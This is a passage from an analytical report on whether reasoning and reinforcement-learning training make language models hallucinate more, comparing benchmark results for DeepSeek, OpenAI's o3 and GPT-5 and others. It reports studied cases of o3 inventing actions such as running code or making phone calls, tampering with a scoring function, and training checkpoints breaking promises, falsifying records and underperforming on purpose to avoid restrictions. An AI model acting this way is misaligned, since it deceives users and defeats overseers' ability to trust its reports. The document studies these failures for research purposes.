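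### Opposite verdicts on DeepSeek-R1

Li and Ng also compared R1 with V3 and reached the opposite conclusion. On all three of their tests, R1 hallucinated more. Their results can stand next to those of Yao and colleagues, since every score here is a percentage where higher is better:

| Test | What the model has to do | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall an obscure fact | 23.8 | 28.5 |
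| TriviaQA | Recall a trivia answer | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating a common misconception | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HalluQA | Give a truthful answer to a question in Chinese | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | Pick the factual one of two given answers | 70.6 | 51.8 |

The two studies are compatible because they measure different abilities. A model can recall more names and dates by searching its memory more thoroughly, yet also reason its way to a popular myth. The tests also score cautious replies differently. SimpleQA and TriviaQA accuracy counts a reply that commits to no answer as a miss. TruthfulQA and HalluQA use a language model to judge whether a reply is truthful, and a noncommittal reply may pass. If R1 commits to an answer more often than V3, that would raise its scores on the recall tests and lower them on the truthfulness tests.

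The HaluEval-QA results need more caution. Each question has two answers to choose from, so guessing gives 50%, and R1 scored barely more than that. The distilled Qwen 7B model scored 11.6% and the distilled Llama 8B 14.6%, which is too far below chance to be explained by ignorance alone. These models either systematically preferred the false answer or, perhaps more likely, often failed to state a choice in a form that the scoring recognised. Li and Ng read 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. They did not do the same for questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so the sample isn't enough to tell whether reasoning caused more errors than it prevented.

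Contrary to their conclusion, Li and Ng found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests, by 3.4 points on TruthfulQA, 7.6 on HaluEval-QA and 2.9 on HalluQA. The two models are not a matched pair, since OpenAI has not published how it trained them, but most of the pairs that support the paper's conclusion are not matched either. For instance, Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct differ in much more than whether they were trained with RL.

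The two studies agree on distilled models. The distilled Qwen 7B scored 6.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 36.7% for the ordinary chat version, and the distilled Llama 8B scored 8.8%, compared with 26.4%. Li and Ng count distilled models as evidence about RL because their reasoning resembles that of models trained with RL. But the distilled models were not themselves trained with rewards, and their errors could equally come from being trained to reproduce answers containing facts they had not learned.

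Even without reasoning or rewards, fine-tuning can improve a model's recall of facts while weakening its resistance to misconceptions. The Tülu 3 paper compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned on the older Tülu 2 data and the other on the new Tülu 3 data. The Tülu 3 version scored higher on PopQA, which tests recall (29.3 versus 23.3), but lower on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to misconceptions (46.8 versus 49.4). The 70-billion-parameter models changed in the same directions. As more of the Tülu 3 data was added, TruthfulQA scores fell while the average across all tests rose.

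### The matched test and the missing experiment

None of these pairs provides a strict enough comparison to support the claim that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual accuracy. Yu and colleagues propose a matched test in which the two versions differ only in the intervention under study. Reasoning must improve and factual reliability must decline by more than preset margins, with statistical uncertainty small enough to rule out smaller effects.

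The step from V3 to R1 shows why the last condition matters. Li and Ng report that the score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 39.2% to 79.8%, while the score on TruthfulQA fell by 7.8 points. With margins of two points, this pair would show both a gain in mathematics and a loss in factual reliability. It would show no such loss if SimpleQA were the measure of factual reliability, because that score rose by 4.7 points. Neither result could establish a trade-off, because the developers changed the data, the rewards and the optimisation together.

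Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources, 34 from their collection of 312 papers and reports and 24 from further searches. All failed this test, even without the requirements about margins and statistical uncertainty, so the main obstacle is study design rather than small samples. Yao and colleagues' pairs compare whole training recipes. In a comparison of long answers, R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than other models, but the answers differed in how much detail they gave. A comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off kept the weights fixed, but the prompts and sampling settings also changed. The overall result was a gain, although some right answers became wrong.

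This leaves the trade-off unresolved. Yu and colleagues say that failing their test is not evidence that training does no harm. They find more support for the narrower idea that rewards favour answering over abstaining, because several training experiments have changed rewards directly. They found no experiment that randomly assigned rewards and measured hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. Measuring all three would ensure that a model couldn't appear more truthful merely by refusing more.

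The *TruthRL* experiment by Wei and colleagues comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the score for abstaining, but its comparison with RLHF does not isolate the effect of the judge.

Public checkpoints would make a fairer comparison affordable. Researchers could take Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and its existing prompts and answers, and have each pair labelled separately by GPT-4o, by people who don't look anything up, and by people who have the correct answer. They could then train one copy of the model on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same, to measure how much of the rise in confident errors depends on who judges the answers and what the judges know.

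## OpenAI's o3: a documented regression and its disputed cause

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model or inspect its earlier checkpoints, so they depend on what its developer reports. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini as successors to o1, its first full reasoning model. The accompanying safety report, *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), shows that o3 gave false answers to questions about people twice as often as o1.

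### The reported figures

OpenAI gives two numbers for each model and test, an accuracy and a hallucination rate. The last three columns here follow from them:

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate when answering | Wrong instead of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
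| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

These calculations assume that both of OpenAI's numbers are shares of all questions and that the models abstained on the rest. This is uncertain, because OpenAI describes both tests as measuring accuracy on "attempted answers". If both numbers were shares of attempted questions, they should add up to 100%, but for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%.

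Alternatively, accuracy may cover all questions while the hallucination rate covers only attempted ones. In that case, o1 would have been wrong on about 9% of PersonQA questions and abstained on 44%, while o3 would have been wrong on about 29% and abstained on 12%. Under either interpretation, o3 abstained far less and made many more errors.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because OpenAI's figures for o4-mini on PersonQA differ by 12 points between two reports, as the gpt-oss comparison showed. The 17-point rise from o1 to o3 is larger, and both scores come from the same report.

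OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more true claims and more false ones. It added that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results." OpenAI left this passage unchanged when it added a section on the models' written reasoning to the web version of the system card in April 2026.

### Where the extra errors came from

On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If each reply counts as one claim, "more claims overall" mostly means that o3 abstained less.

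If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions that o1 answered, and also guessed on 29 of the 37 that o1 didn't, it would have to get 59% of those guesses wrong to match the reported totals. Only 25% of o1's answers were wrong, but o1 presumably skipped the questions that were hardest for it. The error rate across all of o3's answers would then be 36%, even though o3 did no worse on any question that o1 attempted. The same totals could also arise if o3 had learned some facts and lost others. OpenAI published no results for individual questions, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

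Whether o3's extra guesses were worthwhile depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 points to o1's 47. With a one-point penalty per error, o1 leads by 31 to 26. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.7 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 41% under the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues. So a user who wants an answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong would have been better off with o1.

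The change was much smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 answered nine more questions per hundred than o1, with two more right answers and seven more wrong ones. The contrast with PersonQA fits the automated-grader explanation well, since o1 already abstained on few SimpleQA questions.

The SimpleQA result also makes lost knowledge an unlikely cause. Since o1 attempted 91% of the questions and o3 practically all of them, the results are close to what they would be if both models had to answer every question, and o3 still got slightly more right. If o3 had lost many of these facts because of new pretraining data, its accuracy should have dropped. Commercial pressure for longer answers is also a poor explanation, since it should have little effect on tests that ask for a single fact.

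The remaining explanations (human approval, automated graders and distillation) all predict fewer abstentions. But OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and o1 still abstained on more than a third of PersonQA. For automated graders to explain the regression, the rewards or their amount must have changed between the two models, or OpenAI must have done less to teach o3 to admit ignorance.

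Results for other reasoning models also suggest that training a model to reason doesn't have to make it hallucinate more. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the earlier o3-mini hallucinated on only 14.8% of PersonQA questions, less than a third of o4-mini's rate. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its small size, as it later did with gpt-oss, but o3-mini was also small, so size can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps o3-mini simply abstained more often. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less, especially when reasoning.

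### Invented actions

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found a different kind of falsehood when it tested a pre-release version of o3. The model's answers described actions it could not have taken, most often running Python code, although the researchers had given it no tool for doing so. In one case that TechSpot describes, o3 wrote that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer. When a user challenged such a claim, o3 often generated further fabrications to justify it.

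People wrote some of the test conversations. In others, Transluce had another language model play the user and try to draw out false claims about running code. This method is good for finding a behaviour and studying its variations, but it doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Transluce also found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, including o1, were more likely than its GPT-series models to falsely claim that they had used a code tool. This behavior therefore seems to predate o3, which makes it better evidence about reasoning models in general than about the cause of the regression from o1 to o3.

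Users of the released model soon reported similar cases, many of which Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025). o3 told one user who was looking for oatmeal that it had made several phone calls to confirm details about a café, all within eight seconds. Another user, Peter Wildeford, counted three clearly false inventions in about ten hours of use, including one that o3 had added to a draft email. A reader who used o3 for literature reviews checked three sources it had linked for specific figures, and none contained them. Nobody collected comparable reports for o1, so these cases can't show how much the problem grew.

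PersonQA measures false statements about people, whereas most of Transluce's examples are false statements about the model's own actions. Both kinds of error might share a cause, but an explanation of one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

### Transluce's proposed causes

Some of the causes that Transluce suggested could affect any chatbot. Pretraining leaves every model with a tendency to make things up. Models also tend to go along with a user's assumptions, such as that they can run code. Human raters who can't tell whether a model really ran a program may approve of a confident claim that it did. A model that OpenAI trained with a code tool may act as if it has the tool even when it doesn't.

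Human ratings plausibly explain the false claims of having run code, since raters can't easily check such claims from the reply alone. But OpenAI also trained its GPT-series models on human ratings. Unless it used ratings differently for the reasoning models, they don't explain why those models made more of these claims. Transluce therefore also looked for causes specific to the o-series.

Outcome rewards are one possible cause, because they usually give no credit for admitting ignorance. Transluce also suggested that pretending to run code sometimes helps a model reach the right answer, perhaps because it then works through the steps more carefully. Training would then reinforce the pretence along with the answer, even if the grader never rewarded the pretence itself.

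Discarded reasoning is another possible explanation. OpenAI's system removes an o-series model's written reasoning from the conversation before the user's next message. If the user then asks how the model got its answer, the model can no longer read that reasoning, so it has to either say it doesn't know or say something that sounds likely. This could explain many of the elaborate defences, and researchers could test it by leaving the reasoning in place. It can't explain a false claim in the first reply, or any of the errors on PersonQA.

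Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggested a broader mechanism. According to TechSpot's summary, the reinforcement learning used for the o-series may amplify problems that earlier post-training had reduced but not eliminated. On this view, o3 could fabricate more without being taught to, because reinforcement learning undid some of the training that had kept fabrication in check.

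### A judge that cannot see the reasoning

Brendan Halstead and Alek Westover traced false claims of this kind to deliberative alignment, a part of OpenAI's training that was also used for o3. In deliberative alignment, a model first learns from examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written rules. A reward model then scores how well its replies follow those rules, without access to the reasoning behind the replies.

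Suppose a user asks for an answer by a slow, exact method, and the model takes a shortcut instead. It can then start again, admit the shortcut, or say that it followed the instructions. If the answer looks right, a judge who sees only the reply will tend to score a false claim to have followed the instructions above an admission. In the earlier experiment, the customer judging the shopping assistant likewise couldn't see the product table.

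Halstead and Westover tested this by asking models to work through every step of a program that finds the factors of 6,340,427. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, but some of the prompts hinted that it was prime. They compared o1 with o1-preview, an earlier version that, as they understood it, had not gone through the reinforcement-learning stage of deliberative alignment. Across five versions of the prompt, o1-preview made 151 attempts and o1 made 150. In 61 of its attempts, o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the procedure, compared with 123 for o1. o1-preview admitted its shortcuts 60 times and o1 three times.

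The difference is large, but the test was informal, and the percentages in the authors' text (6.7% and 27%) don't match the counts in their table. The authors also acknowledge that o1 may have had additional capabilities training. The results support the idea that something that changed between o1-preview and o1 made false reports more common, but they don't establish that the reward model was the cause.

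### Bluffing, plausibility or improvisation

Readers of Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, disagreed about why o3 made things up. Some thought that it had learned to fool its graders in training and continued to do the same in conversation. One commenter argued that a model that had successfully exploited language models grading its answers against a checklist would behave exactly like o3.

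Some evidence suggested that o3 did exploit graders. OpenAI reported in the system card that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found attempts at reward hacking in about 1% of o3's task attempts. On one task, which was to write a faster program, o3 tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 experiments. The commenter noted that its reasoning had included phrases such as "the cheating way", which is hard to explain as confusion.

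Another commenter thought that many of the fabrications made no sense as bluffs. When o3 said that it had spent "a weekend" reading documents, the claim was obviously false, since the work had taken 36 seconds, and it would not have made any user happier. But a human assistant might have said the same thing truthfully. The commenter therefore thought o3 was improvising a human character, much as a base model continues any text it is given, and guessed that OpenAI had given o3 less of the usual chatbot training or that a great deal of RLVR had scrambled it. The commenter accepted that the invented phone calls and laptop were harder to explain this way, since the model might have gained something if users believed them.

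A third theory, raised on the forum before o3 existed, is that o1-preview learned to sound plausible because an AI judge without internet access scored its replies during training. Such a judge would have scored good-looking fake links as highly as real ones. The discussion concerned a request for more references about brownies. The model's reasoning included a note that it couldn't retrieve web addresses and should format plausible ones, and its reply listed recipes that didn't exist. Sceptics replied that "plausible" can just mean "reasonable", and that language models can reproduce many real web addresses without looking them up.

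The researcher Nathan Lambert also blamed the rewards. *OpenAI's o3* (2025), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the model's oddities a new form of over-optimization, which happens when training is powerful enough to find flaws in the reward. It endorses the theory that o3's odd hallucinations came from "softer verification functions", meaning graders that are less strict than a mathematics checker. A slide in Lambert's *The art of the model* gives a slightly different suspected cause, too much reinforcement learning on long chains of tool use. Stricter graders would help with the first problem but might do little for the second.

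### How the theories fare against the predictions

The apparently rival theories of bluffing and plausibility both depend on a flawed grader to explain o3's invented actions. A grader that only compares the final answer with a correct reference gives no credit for a made-up code run. It could still teach a model to guess, which is enough to explain the PersonQA figures. To explain o3's claim that it ran code on a MacBook, training must have included judges that read the reply and couldn't verify what it said. Both theories therefore belong in the same row of the table as human approval, whether or not the judges were human.

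The explanation in this row predicts falsehoods about things the judge can't check, such as links, code runs and private conversations. The phone calls may also fit, since a judge that reads only text wouldn't know that the reply took eight seconds. The explanation also predicts that people will accept more false answers. Nobody has published a comparison of o1 and o3 like the one that Wen and colleagues made with their own models, so the claim that o3 exploits its judges better than o1 did is a guess.

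The two theories differ in how widely o3 should fabricate. If it only learned to produce plausible links and reports, it should fabricate mainly on requests like those in its training. If it learned to infer what a grader rewards, its behavior should change whenever its inferences about the grader change.

Improvisation has no row of its own because it describes where the content of a false statement comes from, not what made such statements more common. It explains the pointless claims better than the other explanations do. But it doesn't explain why o3 abstains on far fewer PersonQA questions than o1, and it needs an added cause, such as weaker chatbot training, to account for any change between models. It combines easily with Chowdhury's suggestion, in which pretraining supplies the human-sounding material and later rewards weaken the training that had suppressed it.

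### Evidence from o3's checkpoints

In 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published studies of checkpoints from o3's training. The checkpoints came from a period of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, before any safety training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader wanted. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They used training rather than a prompt because the model might have disbelieved a prompt or recognised it as a test.

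Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete a programming task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern on a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. Later checkpoints also favored the grader's preference more on harmless choices of coding style, while their preferences between users and developers changed comparatively little.

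This is the best available evidence for the bluffing theory, since the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would be rewarded. But the late checkpoint also kept its promise more often than the early one when it predicted that the grader would reward honesty. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to graders, and whether that leads to more falsehoods depends on what the model predicts they will reward. The experiment also concerned broken promises, and a model that breaks a promise to finish a task won't necessarily invent a stranger's birthplace.

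Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, give a reason to doubt the simplest version of the theory. They found that the model increasingly reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored during this stretch of training, even on a task where the length of its reasoning hardly changed. But the rate of observed successful reward hacking in training stayed very low, and they found no sign that the model had adopted a generally malicious persona. If o3 rarely cheated its graders in training, it had few successful cheats to generalise from. The observed rate could miss some cases, though, because when a grader accepts a plausible falsehood, the only sign may be a high score.

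The released model also differed greatly from these checkpoints. On one test, the late checkpoint falsified records in 95.2% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the deployed version. On another, where strong results would lead to restrictions on the model, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Later training therefore reduced some kinds of dishonesty but not others, so it is risky to use a checkpoint's behavior to explain that of the released o3.

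### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The system card describes o3's training only in general terms. OpenAI says it used large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and data from the internet, business partners, users and its own trainers. It doesn't say whether o3 and o1 started from the same base model, so a change in pretraining remains possible, although the SimpleQA scores make a large loss of facts unlikely. It also doesn't say whether o3 learned from another model's reasoning before reinforcement learning began, a form of distillation that would also be expected to reduce abstentions. One LessWrong commenter speculated that it had, mainly because the schedule seemed too tight otherwise.

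The missing details about rewards matter even more. Outsiders don't know how much of the training used checkable answers and how much used learned judges, what information those judges received, or how "I don't know" was scored. In the *TruthRL* experiment, changing that score alone turned most of a model's wrong answers into abstentions. If OpenAI scored abstentions differently for o1 and o3, this alone might explain the PersonQA figures, and bluffing would be in dispute only as an explanation for the invented actions.

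OpenAI could narrow down the cause without training anything new by running PersonQA on its early and late checkpoints of o3 and on the finished model. As with Tülu 3, the results would show at which stage the abstentions disappeared. If the late checkpoint still abstained as often as o1, the more likely cause would be the safety and chat training that came afterwards, where human preferences probably had more influence.

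## Error rates of deployed models in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's next generation of models, the GPT-5 family released in August 2025, made far fewer factual errors than o3. In this family, gpt-5-main answers directly, gpt-5-thinking reasons before answering, and gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano are smaller reasoning models.

### GPT-5 and its successors

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on real ChatGPT traffic, with web search available. The last column here is a calculation from the others:

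| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, incorrect claims fell by about 0.8 per answer and correct claims by 0.5, so answers stayed nearly as detailed. A general cut in length would have removed mostly correct claims. The newer model may have known more, or it may have known exactly what o3 knew and left out 1.3 of o3's claims per answer, about six in ten of them false.

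Without web search the differences were much larger. These are the shares of false claims on FActScore, a test based on biographies, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not shown |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | not shown |
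| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |

These rates are per claim, and o3's was four times GPT-4o's. OpenAI had said that o3 made more errors because it made more claims overall, but that could explain the higher rate only if the extra claims were much less reliable than the rest.

Even the smallest GPT-5 model did far better than o3, so size doesn't explain the improvement. For the mini models, the improvement seems to come mainly from learning when to leave something out, not from greater knowledge. gpt-5-thinking-mini had a tenth of o4-mini's error rate on biographies, but on SimpleQA it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini and abstained on half of them.

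OpenAI has said little about how it achieved this. In the GPT-5 system card, it reports "significant advances in reducing hallucinations" and less sycophancy, but it is more specific about sycophancy. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the card, OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. This reward, added after the GPT-4o rollback, discourages the model from seeking approval. It is unlikely to account for the drop on FActScore, because a model can stop flattering people and still invent facts such as birthplaces.

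The improvement wasn't steady. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was thus slightly less factual than its predecessor, and GPT-5.2 reversed the decline. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-5 Thinking's share of incorrect claims was 4.5% in August and 1.1% in December, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Such large changes in opposite directions are very unlikely unless OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error.

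### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

People comparing developers most often cite AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models have no search or other tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. Another language model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

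Jackson and colleagues report a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, calculated as the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully right. They also report a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a one-point penalty per error.

*Bigger models are not the way*, a blog post by arrowtsx (2026), collected the hallucination rates as of June 2026: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. arrowtsx writes that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2.

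The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 depends on which questions are counted. Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57% at its highest reasoning setting, the best of any model that spring. The 86% applies only to the other 43% of questions, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of the whole test. GLM-5.2 was wrong on at most 28%, so it gave fewer wrong answers. But if it got fewer than about 30% of the questions right, the answers it gave were less likely to be correct than GPT-5.5's.

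The same calculation is possible for several other models. The last of these was tested on a revised benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The error rates when answering exclude partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Share wrong | Error rate when answering | Wrong instead of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
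| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (late 2026) | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but when they answered, the two models were wrong at about the same rate. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was five points higher than GPT-5's, although its share of wrong answers was twelve points lower.

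A model can also have a low rate because it answers very few questions. Shortly before the revision, Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B best on this measure, at 1%. That model has about a billion parameters and presumably declined nearly every question.

### What the rankings say about causes

The rates do not follow model size in the way arrowtsx proposes. In the post, arrowtsx argues that very large models never learned to say "I don't know". DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does have a much higher rate than GLM-5.2, with 753 billion. But Claude Fable 5, which arrowtsx also counts among the biggest models in the world, has about half DeepSeek's rate. Jackson and colleagues also found a high rate in the much smaller gpt-oss-120b.

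DeepSeek V4 is one of the few models here whose developers have described the rewards used in training. The model graded its own answers on tasks that are hard to check, so its 94% rate is hard to attribute to human raters. But it also learned from teacher models, so the rate doesn't separate the effects of automated grading from those of distillation.

Developers' rates have also moved in different directions. xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025. By the following spring, Artificial Analysis listed the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest rate, 17%, while OpenAI's rate had gone up. The low rate for Grok 4.20 suggests that training a model to reason does not always make it guess. These results are still consistent with a narrower version of the automated-grader explanation, in which the effect depends on how a developer scores "I don't know".

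Gemini 4 Carbon is the clearest evidence that the trade-off is not necessary, since it seems to have at least as much factual knowledge as GPT-5.5 but gives only a small fraction as many wrong answers. A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, has an even lower hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score is not among the top three. Those figures imply that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so it probably lost some correct answers by declining to answer more often.

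The two versions of the test are not directly comparable. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. The company says the drop reflects the change in questions, not a decline in the models. Gemini 4 Carbon was tested on the harder version, so comparing its score with GPT-5.5's understates Carbon's relative accuracy.

The ranking also depends on the instruction to abstain. Models that follow it will do well, even if they wouldn't abstain for a user who didn't ask them to. Developers now compete on a public score that penalises errors, so they have a reason to train for it. Kalai and colleagues proposed this kind of scoring as a way to reduce errors, and the low error rates of late 2026 are what they would have hoped for, though nobody has shown that the scoring caused them.

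### Good on one test, bad on another

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of longer conversations, gives a very different ranking. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then looks up the cited sources, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

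| Model | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | HalluHard, without search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 81% | 64.8% |
| GLM | 28% (GLM-5.2) | 77.1% (GLM-4.7) |

The GLM row compares two versions, so part of its gap may be real progress. The other two rows use the same models, though possibly with different reasoning effort, and their order is reversed.

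A cautious model with limited knowledge can do well on AA-Omniscience by declining the questions it can't answer. There is much less scope for this on HalluHard, where the user wants an explanation with references. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far less in such answers than in short ones. They also divide errors by the number of claims a model makes, so refusing to answer doesn't lower the error rate. The score therefore depends on how often the model is right when it answers, and by that measure Haiku was no better than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience either.

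HalluHard also has a different standard of proof, counting a true statement as an error if it is attached to the wrong paper. This helps explain why GPT-5.2 with reasoning has 0.8% incorrect claims in OpenAI's test but 53.8% hallucinated claims on HalluHard, or 38.2% with web search. Fan and colleagues also deliberately chose obscure material; half of their research questions come from papers with at most 30 citations. Their judge is imperfect, agreeing with two human annotators on 88% of verdicts about content, but its errors can't explain most of a gap this wide.

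A third benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), compares models' statements with artificial worlds whose true state is known. The top model was again a different one: on the hardest grid-world tasks, o3 had the lowest average error rate, 15.5%, ahead of o3-mini (17.0%) and GPT-5.5 (17.1%). Although o3 is best known for making things up about people, it was evidently good at keeping to facts it had been given.

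### Search and reasoning effort

Web search reduces some errors more than others. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a nonexistent or wrong source for 28.1% of claims without search and 6.4% with it. The cited source failed to support the claim in 73.8% of cases without search and 51.6% with it. Claude Opus 4.5 improved more on this second measure, from 83.9% to 29.5%. On legal questions, however, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

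The amount of reasoning matters about as much as the choice of model. These are Fan and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 on legal questions:

| Reasoning effort | Hallucinated claims | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 647 |
| Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| High | 25.7% | 920 |

Models did much better with some reasoning than with none, but additional reasoning did not reliably help. The reasoning setting made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning modes had nearly the same average across the four subjects. In a separate test with short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning models abstain less therefore doesn't hold for every model family.

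Developers' own reports can also mix reasoning settings. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting in use, which covers most of its traffic, and capability evaluations at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but a reader who compares the mathematics score from the capability evaluations with an error rate from the safety evaluations could see a trade-off that doesn't exist at any single setting.

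### Summarising a document

Models can also make errors about text they are given. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has models summarise short documents and uses a detection model to find unsupported statements. Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* reports a hallucination rate of 14.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, and notes that reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones.

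Reasoning models don't always have high error rates. A kcalhoon page that collects scores from the same summarization test lists a rate of 6.8% for o3 but only 0.8% for o3-mini at high reasoning effort, close to the best result of 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI trained both o3 models to reason, so reasoning alone can't explain why a model adds things to a summary.

R1's result looks like a contradiction of the SimpleQA scores, where R1 beat V3. It isn't one, because a summary tests faithfulness to a source and not factual recall. HKU, the University of Hong Kong, scored the two abilities separately, with these results (higher is better):

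| Model | Factual accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 52 | 80 → 68 |
| Qwen 3, without → with reasoning | 51 → 55 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 3, without → with reasoning | 36 → 29 | 84 → 76 |
| o4-mini | 44 | 96 |

R1 gained a little accuracy and lost faithfulness, consistent with both earlier results. The other two pairs show no common effect of reasoning. The faithfulness scores are all multiples of four, which suggests a test of about 25 items, so R1's 12-point loss may reflect only three answers. Vectara's results on 1,000 documents are much better evidence of that loss.

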